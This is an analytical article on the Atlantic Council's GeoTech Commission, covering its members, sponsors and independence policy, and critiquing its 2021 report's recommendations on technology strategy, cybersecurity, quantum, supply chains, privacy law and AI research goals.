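# The Atlantic Council's GeoTech Commission and its 2021 report on technology and data

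## What was the GeoTech Commission, and who led and paid for it?

The Commission on the Geopolitical Impacts of New Technologies and Data, or GeoTech Commission, was a panel of business executives, former officials, academics and sitting members of the US Congress. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, set it up in March 2020 to advise the United States and its allies on technology and data policy. Its report came out in May 2021, with recommendations on subjects including data privacy, pandemic warning and the security of commercial satellites. In 2025 the Council started a second GeoTech Commission, on artificial intelligence.

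The Atlantic Council was founded in 1961. The MacArthur Foundation, which has given it grants, describes it as a non-partisan institution devoted to transatlantic cooperation and international security. The Council considers close relationships with governments, companies and civil society groups central to its mission, and it relies on donations from all of them and from individuals.

A think tank's commission has no legal power to compel testimony or spend public money, and no agency has to answer its recommendations. It relies on persuasion, which depends on its members' standing and their access to people in power. The Atlantic Council's annual report, *GeoTech Center* (2021), calls the commission "an advisory board" and says the main task for 2021 was to "scale and socialize" the recommendations, meaning to get others to adopt them. Who sat on the commission and who paid for it therefore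 affects how much weight its advice deserves. Most of the public record on both points comes from the Council's own press releases, event write-ups and the back pages of the report.

### From launch to publication

The Council launched the commission on 11 March 2020, together with the GeoTech Center, a new center for technology and data policy that would house it. On the same day, the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic. The center began with a staff of one. By the end of the year it had eleven people, all working remotely, and had held more than fifty public events.

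In its launch announcement, the Atlantic Council promised a report "later this year", in time to inform policymakers and the public around the November elections. After the vote, the Council published *A presidential agenda for the GeoTech Decade*, a short essay by the center's director, David Bray, addressed to the incoming Biden administration. The commission's report did not appear until 26 May 2021. In the press release from the Atlantic Council (2021), Bray described the work as "14 months in the making" and did not mention the earlier target. The pandemic is the obvious explanation for the six-month delay, though the Council did not offer it in the release. The pandemic certainly shaped the report, whose chapter on global health starts from the slow response of governments and health organisations to COVID-19.

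The delay also changed the report's audience. The report was meant for an election season but reached an administration four months into its term and a Congress whose members were already sponsoring bills on several of the same subjects.

Bray's essay introduced the phrase "GeoTech Decade", which the commission would use to frame its work. He meant a period in which data and technology would disproportionately affect geopolitics, competition between countries and their chances to cooperate. He argued that companies and some individuals now have capabilities that only the security agencies of large states had thirty or forty years earlier. Governments have lost their monopoly on the best technology and often have to catch up with private firms, so they need those firms, and each other, to do things they once did alone.

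The Atlantic Council's *Report of the Commission on the Geopolitical Impacts of New Technologies* (2021) calls 2021 to 2031 the GeoTech Decade, following a decade of counterterrorism (2001 to 2011) and a decade of falling trust in government and large technology companies (2011 to 2021). *How to solve today's tech challenges*, the Atlantic Council's record of the launch event, gives a slightly different version, in which the coming ten years would fix in place the social effects of trends that had already begun. In both versions the term is more a framing device than a forecast, because technology and data would "significantly affect" geopolitics under almost any course of events, and the definition sets no threshold for judging it wrong. In practice, it gave the recommendations a 2031 horizon and a reason for urgency.

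### The co-chairs, the commissioners and the staff

Two executives ran the commission as working co-chairs. John Goodman was chief executive of Accenture Federal Services, the consulting firm's arm for US government clients in defence, intelligence, health and civilian work. He had spent five years in government, partly as a deputy under secretary of defense. Teresa Carlson was a vice president of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, where she had founded the division that sells to governments. By the time the report appeared, she had left to become president and chief growth officer of Splunk, a data-software company. AWS still had a seat on the commission through Max Peterson, who held her former post as head of its public-sector business. A later roster, the Atlantic Council's *GeoTech Commission*, lists him as co-chair in her place.

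Below the co-chairs sat fourteen commissioners. The largest block came from national security:

- Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security
- Michael Rogers, a former chairman of the House Intelligence Committee
- Susan Gordon, until 2019 the second-ranking official in the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies
- Frances Townsend, homeland security adviser to President George W. Bush
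- James Stavridis, a retired admiral who had commanded NATO's forces

Most of them had since moved into business. Chertoff chaired the board of the US subsidiary of the arms maker BAE Systems, Stavridis worked for the investment firm Carlyle, and Townsend was an executive at the games company Activision Blizzard.

Another five came from companies: Peterson; Paul Daugherty, Accenture's chief technology officer; Vint Cerf of Google, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols; Anthony Scriffignano, chief data scientist at the business-information firm Dun & Bradstreet; and Pascal Marmier, a former Swiss diplomat who headed a foundation at SICPA, a maker of security inks and authentication systems. Two were academics: Ramayya Krishnan of Carnegie Mellon University and Shirley Ann Jackson, a physicist who was president of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and had chaired the Nuclear Regulatory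 Commission. Zia Khan came from the Rockefeller Foundation. Maurice Sonnenberg, of the investment bank Guggenheim Securities, had been an outside adviser to five presidential administrations.

The commissioners had long experience of how Washington buys and uses technology, but they were less representative of the people it affects. None came from a trade union, a consumer group or a privacy organisation, although the report has chapters on the future of work and on trust in the digital economy. No allied government had a seat either, although the report addresses allies throughout.

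The report names an executive team of three. Bray directed both the center and the commission. Stephanie Wander, his deputy at the center, had experience running large innovation projects. Peter Brooks, a consultant, was a national security analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the US government. Other staff and fellows drafted particular parts. For example, the Council's cybersecurity group contributed to an appendix on software supply chains, and two analysts from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory helped with the research on misinformation.

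Bray had spent most of his career in public service. From 2000 to 2005 he worked on the response to bioterrorism, including the technology side of the response to the 2001 anthrax attacks, and he spent part of 2009 in Afghanistan. He then directed a national commission that reviewed the research programmes of the US intelligence agencies, and from 2013 to 2017 he was a senior executive at a federal agency. The Society for Science's biography, *David Bray*, also lists him as executive director of the People-Centered Internet coalition from 2017 to 2020, when Cerf was its chairman. Sonnenberg had co-chaired the intelligence research commission, so two of the fourteen GeoTech commissioners had led bodies where Bray was the senior staff member.

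### What the four members of Congress did

The commission also had four honorary co-chairs from Congress. Two were Democrats, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia and Representative Suzan DelBene of Washington state, and two were Republicans, Senator Rob Portman of Ohio and Representative Michael McCaul of Texas. All held useful positions. By May 2021, for instance, Warner chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee and McCaul was the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The commission could call itself bipartisan because of them, and in the press release for the report, Carlson spoke of "bi-partisan buy-in from U.S. Congress".

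There is less on record about what they did than that phrase suggests. At the 2020 launch, McCaul said lawmakers were "ready and willing to advance the ideas" the commission produced (Wemer, 2020, *Setting a roadmap to achieve “Tech for Good”*). The Atlantic Council's programme lists a policy adviser from Warner's office as moderator of one of the day's two panels. A staff member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee later helped to review the report. When it came out, Warner and DelBene spoke at the launch sessions and McCaul supplied prepared remarks. Portman also supplied remarks, which Sonnenberg delivered, according to Golden's (2021) account on the Council's website, *New technologies will reshape the world in the next decade*.

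Two weeks later the Atlantic Council published warm, mostly general statements from all four. In *Senator Rob Portman on ensuring the United States continues its tradition* (2021), Portman agreed that the country needed a shift in geopolitical strategy. In *Senator Mark Warner on creating strategic joint partnerships to compete with China* (2021), Warner called the report an important step in defending democratic values. McCaul was more specific, thanking the commission in *Representative Michael T. McCaul on ensuring a future where technology is harnessed* (2021) for supporting his CHIPS for America Act, a bill to expand semiconductor manufacturing in the United States.

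Other honorary co-chairs had bills on related subjects. In March 2021 the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2021) announced his bill for a State Department office to build a technology partnership among democracies, which the report cites in its first chapter. DelBene used her launch remarks to promote her Information Transparency and Personal Data Control Act. UNC (the University of North Carolina) noted in its introduction to an interview with her that the bill would create a national data privacy standard. The commission also recommended such a standard.

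These bills came before the report, so where the two agree, the commission was supporting its honorary co-chairs' proposals at least as much as they were adopting its ideas. In the Council's accounts of their statements, none of the four endorsed the recommendations as a whole. Bray's description of the report as a "consensus of public and private sector leaders" is safest to read as describing the working members.

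### The sponsors and their seats

The Council credited Accenture Federal Services and Amazon Web Services (AWS) with the support that made the commission possible, but its press release gave no amounts. The GeoTech Center had an overlapping set of backers, with four "founding partners" (Accenture, SICPA, the Rockefeller Foundation and Carnegie Mellon University) and AWS as a "corporate supporter". A later Atlantic Council list of partners adds a government body, the National Program for Artificial Intelligence of the United Arab Emirates, which was the only one of the six with no one on the commission.

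| Backer | What it supported | People on the commission |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture | The center; the commission, through Accenture Federal Services | Goodman (co-chair), Daugherty |
| Amazon Web Services | The center and the commission | Peterson; Carlson (co-chair) until she moved to Splunk |
| SICPA | The center | Marmier |
| Rockefeller Foundation | The center | Khan; Stavridis, who chaired the foundation's board |
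| Carnegie Mellon University | The center | Krishnan |

Counting Carlson, that makes eight of the sixteen working members. Both co-chairs sat on the Council's own board in May 2021, as did Chertoff, Rogers, Stavridis and Townsend. Only five of the sixteen (Cerf, Gordon, Jackson, Scriffignano and Sonnenberg) had neither a post with a backer nor a seat on the board.

Recruiting this way is defensible, because people who sell cloud services and consulting to federal agencies know a good deal about how those agencies handle data, and a think tank naturally turns first to people it already knows. But the two sponsors also had a commercial interest in the commission's conclusions. The commission addressed much of its advice to the federal government, their customer, and listed cloud computing among the technologies in which the United States had to keep its lead.

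The sponsors' staff also helped with the report. The acknowledgements thank eight people from the "Commission Co-Chair teams" for their help, expertise and "technical review". One was the House committee staff member. The other seven worked for the sponsors, four for Accenture or its federal arm and three for AWS. Going by their titles, four of the seven worked in government relations or public policy, and the rest in strategy, marketing or customer relations. None had an engineering or research title. Lobbying and policy staff are an odd choice for a technical review, and the acknowledgements name their employers without mentioning that those employers had paid for the commission. However, reviewers often improve a draft without biasing it, and the acknowledgements do not show what these reviewers changed.

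### The independence policy

The Council answers such concerns in a notice on the report's inside cover. According to the notice, the authors "are solely responsible for its analysis and recommendations", and neither the Council nor any donor decides what the report concludes or has to agree with it. Under the Atlantic Council's *Intellectual Independence Policy*, the Council takes no positions as an institution, and every donor must agree that it keeps control of the content and conclusions of its projects. The Council writes this condition into an acceptance letter for every gift of $250 or more. It also declines anonymous gifts, with some exceptions for individuals, and cites its annual disclosure of donors and the breadth of its funding as further safeguards.

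These are real protections, because a company that signed such a letter could not demand a particular recommendation in return for its money or block one it disliked, and readers can find out who the donors are. But the notice depends on keeping donors separate from the authors who decide what a report concludes, and in this commission the two groups overlapped. Goodman was chief executive of one donor and co-chair of the commission, which issued the recommendations. The rule against donor control did not keep him, Daugherty or Peterson from shaping the conclusions as members, or their colleagues from commenting on drafts. A promise about conclusions also does not settle who chooses the subject, and the Council affirms that it "respects donor intent" in the same donor policy that protects its control.

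Outside scrutiny has focused on the Council's funding in general. The New York Times (2014) investigated foreign governments' payments to think tanks and quoted the Council's chief executive, Frederick Kempe, defending the Council: "Our currency is our credibility." The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) found that the Council took $2.53 million from Pentagon contractors in 2024, more than any other American foreign policy think tank that discloses its donors. The Center for a New American Security was second, with $1.42 million. The Quincy Institute is itself a think tank and a critic of the Council's views on war with Iran. Its total for 2024 does not cover what Accenture and AWS gave in 2020.

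In a separate brief, the Quincy Institute said that researchers who depend on a funder may censor themselves, and that institutions may filter out people whose views would not fit. This influence is subtler than a donor dictating a conclusion. No acceptance letter can prevent it, and it leaves little trace in a finished document. The best available check on the GeoTech Commission is to compare its proposals with its sponsors' business interests.

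## What technology strategy did the 2021 report propose?

The commission's main proposal was a single long-term technology strategy for the US government, with Congress checking progress every year. It also made proposals on cybersecurity, quantum technology, data and artificial intelligence, supply chains, health, space and work. Under many of these, federal agencies would buy more technology and services, which both sponsors sell. However, the commission did not ask the government to favour a particular company in any of its numbered recommendations.

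### How the report is built

The first six of the seven chapters in the Atlantic Council's report each start with findings, move to a general "approach" and end with recommendations, most of them addressed to the administration or to Congress. Chapter 7, on work, does not follow this pattern and has no numbered recommendations. The report lists 38 recommendations: six on technology leadership, nine on cybersecurity and quantum technology, eight on data and AI, four on supply chains, six on health and five on space.

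The commission marked 21 of the 38 proposals as priorities, without ranking them or explaining the choice. A list that includes more than half of the proposals gives officials little idea where to start. It also omits the technology partnership among democracies, which the Atlantic Council's executive summary presents as one of the main steps. On the day of release, AFCEA's *Atlantic Council Releases Report on the Geopolitical Impacts of Emerging Technologies*, written for an association of military communications and electronics professionals, highlighted three quantum proposals, two of which were not on the priority list.

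### One strategy, six goals

The commission recommended that the administration write a National and Economic Security Technology Strategy (Recommendation 1.1). The White House had published a National Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies in October 2020, but the commission thought that strategy needed a detailed implementation plan. The new strategy would set long-term goals, informed by assessments of other countries' capabilities and plans. It would also explain how to direct government work, encourage private investment and keep skilled people in the country. Congress would review milestones and budgets every year.

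The commission set a goal for each of six technology areas:

| Technology area | Long-term goal |
|---|---|
| Communications, data science and cloud computing | A foundation for trustworthy digital infrastructure |
| AI, sensors and connected devices | Trustworthy algorithms that need less data and power |
| Biotechnology and genomics | A global system that quickly detects new pathogens and finds treatments |
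| Space and undersea technology | Constant, high-resolution monitoring of the whole planet in near-real time |
| Autonomous systems, robotics and decentralised energy | Coordinated protocols for testing modular systems and evaluating emergent behaviour |
| Quantum technology, nanotechnology and advanced microelectronics | A national infrastructure for quantum research and testing, and faster practical use |

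Some of the goals are more specific than others. An outsider could check whether anyone is monitoring the whole planet in near-real time, but a "foundation" for trustworthy infrastructure is closer to a purpose than a result. The last goal covers only quantum technology, so microelectronics has no goal of its own. The commission also argued that the United States and its allies must succeed in all six areas, which together cover most advanced technology. That avoids deciding what to give up, which is the hardest part of a strategy.

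To support its emphasis on practical demonstrations, the commission drew on an analysis by Bhavya Lal of the Institute for Defense Analyses, who described five models of American innovation policy. During the Second World War, the government had urgent problems to solve and quickly turned inventions into usable equipment. During the Cold War, it concentrated on basic science. Lal concluded that basic research also needs institutions that carry it through to development and later stages.

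The statistical evidence is weaker. The commission reported that US government spending on research and development grew by 4.3 percent a year from 2000 to 2017, which put the country in sixth place, while China's grew by 17.3 percent. It mislabelled these figures, which come from a National Science Foundation chart of all domestic research spending, including by business. Science & Enterprise, a science news site, gave the same growth rates for total spending and noted that businesses provide 70 percent of the US total. The figures therefore show that China was catching up overall, but not whether US government spending had lagged, as the commission argued.

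Growth rates also make a country's spending look more impressive when it starts from a low base. At these rates, US spending doubled in 17 years and China's rose about fifteenfold, yet in 2017 the United States still spent more, $549 billion against $496 billion after adjusting for price differences. The commission concluded that the government must spend more on research in critical areas, but none of the chapter's six recommendations includes this request or specifies an amount.

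### Companies, allies and rights

Recommendation 1.2 proposed a "Global GeoTech Alliance and Executive Council", an advisory body of US companies and officials from seven parts of the government, including the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and the Defense and Commerce departments. Despite its name, it would have no foreign members. It could also bring new members to the President's Intelligence Advisory Board. According to the Atlantic Council's biographies, two commissioners had served on that board. Jackson co-chaired it from 2014 to 2017, and Sonnenberg sat on it for eight years under President Clinton, when it had a slightly different name.

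This proposal would probably help companies like the sponsors more than any other in chapter 1, because it would give business a regular place beside the agencies that buy from it and regulate it. The commission didn't say who would choose the companies or how the council would handle conflicts of interest.

In Recommendation 1.3, the commission proposed a "new multilateral mechanism" for the United States and other democracies to coordinate technology policy, standards and development. Members would share data and research results and look for joint projects. The commission also wanted the United States to do more in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body. It didn't name the countries that should join the new mechanism or say whether they would take on binding commitments.

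In Recommendation 1.4, the commission proposed a yearly review of whether other countries use technology in ways that infringe their citizens' rights, to help the US government choose its partners. The review would not cover the United States. Recommendation 1.5 is broader. Under it, seven agencies and offices would assess whether particular applications of technology, presumably including American ones, could violate rights or undermine security. They would use open criteria and suggest ways to reduce the risks, but the commission didn't say what should happen if they judged an application harmful.

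### The price of joining Horizon Europe

The GeoTech Commission gave one example of what cooperation with allies might cost. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, has a budget of €95.5 billion, and countries outside the EU can join as associated members by contributing money. The European Commission had proposed that the United Kingdom contribute in proportion to the size of its economy, which was 18 percent of the EU's. The US economy was 137 percent of the EU's, so the GeoTech Commission applied that percentage to the budget and calculated a "required contribution of $131.4 billion" for the United States.

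The sum is given in dollars but should be in euros. Multiplying €95.5 billion by 1.37 gives €130.8 billion, and a slightly less rounded percentage gives €131.4 billion. At the spring 2021 exchange rate of about $1.20 to the euro, the contribution would have been nearly $158 billion, or more than $22 billion a year.

A more serious problem is that the United States would pay more than the programme's entire budget. The EU had not asked for this amount. The GeoTech Commission had extended a proposal for the United Kingdom to an economy more than seven times as large. The estimate is not a realistic price for cooperation, though it is a good argument that the formula makes no sense for a country the size of the United States.

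American researchers could also take part without their country becoming an associated member. They had joined 1.5 percent of the projects in the previous programme, Horizon 2020. The commission attributed this low share to the agreements that participants had to sign, which caused US institutions problems over intellectual property, liability, audits and export controls. Those problems look easier to negotiate than a $158 billion bill. The commission suggested Horizon Europe as a possible place to cooperate in two recommendations (1.3 and 2B.1), but none of its recommendations deals with these problems or with the formula.

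### Cybersecurity after SolarWinds

In December 2020, while the commission was at work, a major breach of government and company networks became public. Attackers had hidden malicious code in an update to Orion, a SolarWinds program that IT departments use to monitor networks. As many as 18,000 customers downloaded the update. The breach is the main example in the cybersecurity half of chapter 2, and an appendix examines it in detail.

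According to the appendix, Orion was on the Defense Department's list of approved products and had a recognised but low-level security certificate, so better compliance with existing standards might not have stopped the attack. Agencies also weren't following the guidance they had. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 23 civilian agencies and found that none had adopted all seven basic practices for managing supply-chain risk, and 14 had adopted none of them.

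The commission's main answer was for the government to continuously monitor network traffic, known weaknesses, suppliers and updates (Recommendation 2A.2). Most certification schemes review products and suppliers monthly, yearly or every three years, but software changes all the time, so a supplier can pass its review and send out a compromised update a week later. The Department of Homeland Security would assess which products agencies can trust and share the results with states and smaller companies.

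Three other recommendations support this one: updating the plan for carrying out the National Cyber Strategy (2A.1), helping agencies that lag behind guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2A.3), and giving companies regular information about threats (2A.4). All of this work needs staff, but the commission counted 521,000 unfilled cybersecurity jobs in the country, 37,000 of them in the federal government.

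More monitoring and modernisation would also mean more work for companies like the sponsors. The commission suggested in Recommendation 2A.2 that extra federal money could support pilot programmes for "shared security and cloud computing services". But it asked for a study of whether to extend the Defense Department's cybersecurity certification to the whole government, which could put new demands on the same contractors.

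### Quantum technology

Quantum information science uses the behaviour of atoms, light and other very small systems to compute, communicate and measure. The commission worried that quantum computers could eventually break some of the encryption that protects data. It also worried that China was treating the field as a strategic technology, with a new national laboratory and close coordination between government, universities and industry. The commission wanted the United States to do more than cooperate with allies on basic research.

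The commission was clearer about who should do what in quantum technology. A federal subcommittee would agree with allies on milestones (2B.1). DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, would turn prototypes into equipment that works in the field, including hybrids of quantum and ordinary computers (2B.3). NIST was already developing encryption that could resist quantum computers, and would extend its work to standards for quantum technology in general (2B.4). The Energy Department, NIST and DARPA would oversee a national network of research and testing centers (2B.5).

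The commission called for "broad and significant investment" but didn't say how much more it wanted than the $1.2 billion over five years that Congress had authorised in 2018. Sharing results with allies speeds up research, but the same results can help an attacker read sensitive communications. The commission asked for new guidance on what the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies could share, but didn't suggest what the limits should be.

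### Supply chains and semiconductors

Chapter 4 begins with America's dependence on foreign ingredients for generic drugs and on foreign semiconductors. The commission called reliance on chip plants in Taiwan and South Korea a fundamental risk. It also noted that the United States imported 80 percent of its rare earth elements directly from China. Many electronics and weapons require these elements. Companies often can't tell how exposed they are, because they know their own suppliers but not the firms three or four steps further up the supply chain.

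For supply chains, the report mostly proposed gathering better information. The White House science office would set criteria for critical resources, including ordinary goods such as steel and auto parts (4.1). The Department of Homeland Security would report on their supply chains every year, and Congress would require related budget requests to follow the report's priorities (4.2). The United States and its allies would also test supply chains against different scenarios, much as regulators run stress tests on banks (4.4). The commission admitted that companies hold most of the data and may not want to share it. It raised the possibility of incentives, or of a narrower test using whatever data companies would provide.

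Under Recommendation 4.3, the national cyber director would develop a strategy to deter attacks on digital supply chains using every available tool, from diplomacy and sanctions to military action. The appendix on SolarWinds presents deterrence as less promising, because it is hard to identify the attackers precisely and in public.

In the overview, the commission says the United States needs to invest in an assured supply of semiconductors, since new plants are expensive and take a long time to build, but none of its four recommendations is for that investment. The commission supported existing policy on chips but added little to it. The chapter mostly describes steps the government had already taken, such as incentives for American chip plants in the defence act for 2021 and a $1.5 billion DARPA programme to reinvent defence electronics.

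### Health, space and work

The main health proposal is a global early warning system for pandemics (5.1). It would combine test results and hospital data with less conventional signals, such as wastewater, internet searches and market trends. Once the signals crossed a threshold, a warning could go out across the network, so no single government or agency could hold it back. The proposal responds to the failure during COVID-19, when reliance on official information from China delayed the response, but the system would still struggle to get data from countries that refused to take part. In space, the commission wanted the armed forces to make more use of large fleets of small commercial satellites, which are harder to disable than a few big ones. It asked the government to treat commercial space as critical infrastructure, with the Commerce Department in charge (6.3), and to protect important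 space technologies from foreign buyers (6.2). It also wanted an international conference on when a commercial satellite that helps an army becomes a legitimate target (6.4).

In recommendation 1.6, the commission asks the Labor Department for a programme that matches people to needed skills faster and trains workers and companies to use advanced technology. Chapter 7 adds ideas such as better vocational courses, tax incentives for employers who train their staff, and affordable broadband. Its strongest argument is that employers could find more good candidates by rewriting their job descriptions, since a study cited by the commission found that 29 million workers without a four-year degree had the skills for a significantly better-paid occupation. The commission wrote that its recommendations would be "meaningless" if governments ignored people, yet chapter 7 doesn't give any agency a task.

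### Named agencies, but no budgets or deadlines

Roughly 17 of the 24 recommendations in chapters 2, 4, 5 and 6 assign a task to a particular agency or office. Chapter 1, the core of the strategy, is vaguer. Only Recommendation 1.6 assigns a task to a single department, while 1.2 and 1.5 list several agencies without putting any in charge. Recommendation 2A.3 wouldn't work as written. It calls for the administration to "require" the GAO to review how agencies monitor their systems, but the GAO works for Congress, not the administration.

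None of the 38 recommendations includes a specific funding request or a completion date, although a few include yearly reviews or reports. Most dollar figures in the report are amounts Congress had already approved or other people's cost estimates. For example, the commission cited a study estimating that it would cost at least $2.8 billion to take one vaccine for each of 11 epidemic diseases through early trials. The commission could have used this estimate to price its own proposal on vaccine development (5.5), but it didn't.

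Leaving out the numbers is partly defensible, because agencies know their costs better than a think tank does, and a mixed panel can agree on a direction more easily than on a budget. But the commission had told the government to tie its technology objectives to "specific timeframes", and it offered none itself. In its conclusion, it compared its work with *Science, the Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report in which Vannevar Bush, the government's wartime research director, called for a national research foundation. It was easy to check whether Congress had created one, whereas an official could claim success on a recommendation like "strengthen international collaboration on science and technology" after a single new agreement.

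## What did the report recommend on artificial intelligence and data?

The commission covered data and AI mainly in chapter 3 of the Atlantic Council report, which is about trust in the digital economy. Its most concrete proposal there was a national privacy law. On AI, it proposed a research goal, a larger US role in an international body, demonstration projects and a study. Bray (2025) attached the report to his written statement for a House hearing and named only one of its subjects, trust in the digital economy.

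### Trust as the starting point

The commission argued that a country gets the full benefit of AI and digital services only if people trust them. That trust depends on whether the technology meets people's needs for privacy, security, transparency and accountability. Data breaches, malicious apps and disinformation weaken trust, as do automated decisions when people discover that the system is biased or uses their data unethically.

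The evidence for this is weak. To show that lost trust is costly, the commission cited an estimate by the security company McAfee that cyber incidents cost about $575 billion in 2014. It also cited an estimate by Accenture, whose federal arm sponsored the commission, that companies could lose $5.2 trillion in revenue over five years. Neither figure measures how much less people use a service when they distrust it. The commission itself called 2011 to 2021 a decade of falling trust in large technology companies, but those companies grew enormously in the same years. People evidently keep using services they distrust, perhaps because their friends and employers use them too. That is a better argument for privacy rules than the commission's, because people who can't easily avoid a service need protection whether they trust it or not.

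### Two kinds of privacy law

In 2021 the United States had no general federal privacy law, only federal laws for particular areas, such as health records, and a patchwork of state rules. State legislators had proposed more than 150 privacy laws in 2019 alone.

The obvious model was the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers any organisation that collects, uses or stores data about people in the EU. People can see, correct, erase and move their data, and object to its use. National authorities can fine organisations that break the rules.

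The commission called this model prescriptive because an organisation complies by showing that it followed the required procedures. Under an outcome-based law, the organisation would have to achieve a certain level of protection but could choose how. For example, if a hospital wants to share patient records with researchers, a prescriptive law might require it to remove names and addresses and document each step. An outcome-based law might let the hospital use any method that prevents people from working out who the patients are.

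The difference matters because, in the commission's view, current rules do not adequately address software that can combine loosely related sources and infer facts that people meant to keep private. The hospital could follow every step and still expose its patients if someone matched their birth dates and postcodes with another database. An outcome-based law would cover that failure. But regulators can only enforce an outcome they can measure, and the commission acknowledged that no agreed standards existed for measuring privacy.

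The report credited outcome-based bills in Congress with leaving room for innovation, and the GDPR with wider acceptance around the world, which makes it easier to align rules across borders. It didn't choose between the two models. They differ less than the chapter suggests, because its main example of the outcome-based approach, DelBene's bill, would also impose procedures by requiring companies to explain their privacy policies, obtain consent and undergo independent audits.

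### The national privacy standard

In Recommendation 3.1, the commission asked Congress to create a national privacy standard with eight principles:

1. Appropriate use: the standard defines which organisations it covers, what data they may collect and why, and how they must secure it.
2. Nondiscriminatory use: organisations may not use the data to discriminate against legally protected groups.
3. Informed participation: people see the privacy policy before anyone collects their data, and must expressly agree. They can later withdraw their consent and have the organisation destroy or transfer the data.
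4. Public reporting: organisations regularly report what data they collect, keep and destroy, and which groups of people it comes from.
5. Independent audit: an outside auditor checks each organisation every year, and regulators can carry out audits of their own.
6. Enforcement: federal and state authorities can pursue violations.
7. Preemption: the standard overrides state privacy laws that are inconsistent with it.
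8. Consumer protection: the standard doesn't interfere with consumer protection laws on other subjects.

Apart from the ban on discrimination, most of these are again procedures, and several resemble the GDPR. The commission wanted the standard to work alongside other countries' rules, which chapter 1 of its report said would require "a heightening of US standards". It also wanted stricter treatment for more sensitive data, and wanted the form of consent to depend on the type of data and its use.

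Preemption is usually among the most contested parts of an American privacy bill. Companies that operate nationwide, including the sponsors, would rather follow one law than fifty. States such as California, which already had its own privacy law, want to be able to go further than Congress. DelBene's bill would override most state privacy laws. The commission's version sounds narrower because it would override only inconsistent state laws, but the commission didn't define "inconsistent". For example, the eight principles don't mention private lawsuits. If a state let people sue companies that misuse their data, a court might uphold that rule because a company could obey both laws. Another court might strike it down, concluding that Congress meant to leave enforcement to officials.

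The commission knew that an outside audit can miss a great deal. It cited a 2018 New York Times article about an audit that approved Facebook's privacy policies even after the Cambridge Analytica leak, in which a political consulting firm obtained data on millions of users. Giving regulators their own audits is a sensible safeguard, but the commission didn't say who would choose and pay the outside auditors for the yearly audits, which strongly affects how independent those auditors are.

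Recommendation 3.1 ends by calling for regulation of experiments that platforms run on their users without consent, which fits a privacy law well enough. It also calls for standards for content moderation, the decisions platforms make about which posts to remove or hide. Setting those standards raises free speech questions that the chapter doesn't discuss, and Congress would probably find this part harder to agree on than the rest of the standard.

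### The cost of protecting data

Under Recommendation 3.2, NIST would develop technical definitions of privacy, measure how useful data remains once protected, and test privacy-preserving technologies at full scale. These include homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, and differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person. NIST would run the tests against the GDPR as well as US law. That would help American companies with European customers, although European regulators wouldn't have to accept NIST's findings. In a quicker programme, NIST and three health and science agencies would try out the technologies on health data during large outbreaks.

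The commission warned that privacy and usefulness often conflict. It gave no numbers, but a survey method called randomised response illustrates the trade-off. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people whether they have ever used a certain illegal drug, and 100 of them have. Each person secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer yes for heads or no for tails.

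If everyone follows the rules, about 300 people will say yes: 50 of the 500 who answer truthfully, and 250 of the 500 who leave it to the coin. The researchers know that the coin accounts for about 250, so they can work out that 50 in 500, or 10 percent, have used the drug. But they can't tell much about any one person, because only 75 of the 300 who said yes have actually used it. The price is accuracy, since the coin flips add chance variation to the result. If fewer people answer truthfully, privacy improves and the estimate gets worse:

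| Share who answer truthfully | Margin of error (95% confidence) | Chance that a person who said yes has used the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | ±1.9 percentage points | 100% |
| Half | ±5.7 percentage points | 25% |
| A quarter | ±12.1 percentage points | 16% |

With the single coin flip, researchers would need more than nine times as many people to match the accuracy of an ordinary survey. In the last row, the margin of error is larger than the figure they want to estimate.

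NIST could calculate a table like this for many uses of data, but it couldn't determine which row is right, because that depends on how much harm a leak would do and how much society needs the answer. The commission noted that people weigh these things differently, but didn't suggest who should decide.

### Measuring and auditing trust

Under Recommendation 3.3, NIST would also develop ways to measure how much people trust the digital economy. The commission gave the example of a framework from a *Harvard Business Review* article, which has four parts: how safe the digital environment is, how much effort it takes to use, what people think of government and business leaders, and how much they use digital services. Use is a doubtful measure of trust, since people also use services they distrust. A coalition of agencies, companies, research centers and standards bodies would then develop international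 standards. The commission didn't list consumer groups among the coalition's members.

Congress would also assign an organisation to audit trust (3.4), and the commission suggested the GAO or independent third parties. The auditor would check whether measures to protect trust are effective and meet the standards. It would also advise Congress on new laws, hear concerns from the public and from companies, and have an ombudsman for appeals. The commission didn't make clear whether the auditor would examine companies, government agencies or both. The GAO mostly examines federal programmes, so routine inspections of private firms would be a big change. The proposal doesn't give the auditor any power to demand information or impose penalties.

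The commission put this auditor on its priority list but left off recommendations 3.2 and 3.3, which would produce the definitions and measures the auditor needs. Without those, the auditor would have to invent its own test of trust or use existing security standards.

The chapter has two other priorities, both more modest than the privacy standard and the auditor. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, would review standards for trustworthy digital infrastructure (3.5). The National Science Foundation would fund a curriculum to teach the public how to judge whether information is credible and authentic (3.6). The curriculum is the commission's most developed response to disinformation, and it relies mostly on people to evaluate information for themselves.

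### The proposals on AI

The commission's technology strategy (1.1) set a research goal of developing "testable, tunable, and trusted AI algorithms" that could cope with sparse or corrupted data and would need much less data, power and time than those of 2021. People could check how such systems behave and adjust them, and smaller organisations could more easily afford them. But the commission gave no target figures, so it is hard to say what would count as reaching the goal. The goal also ran against a strong trend of making language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, more capable largely by using more data and computing power.

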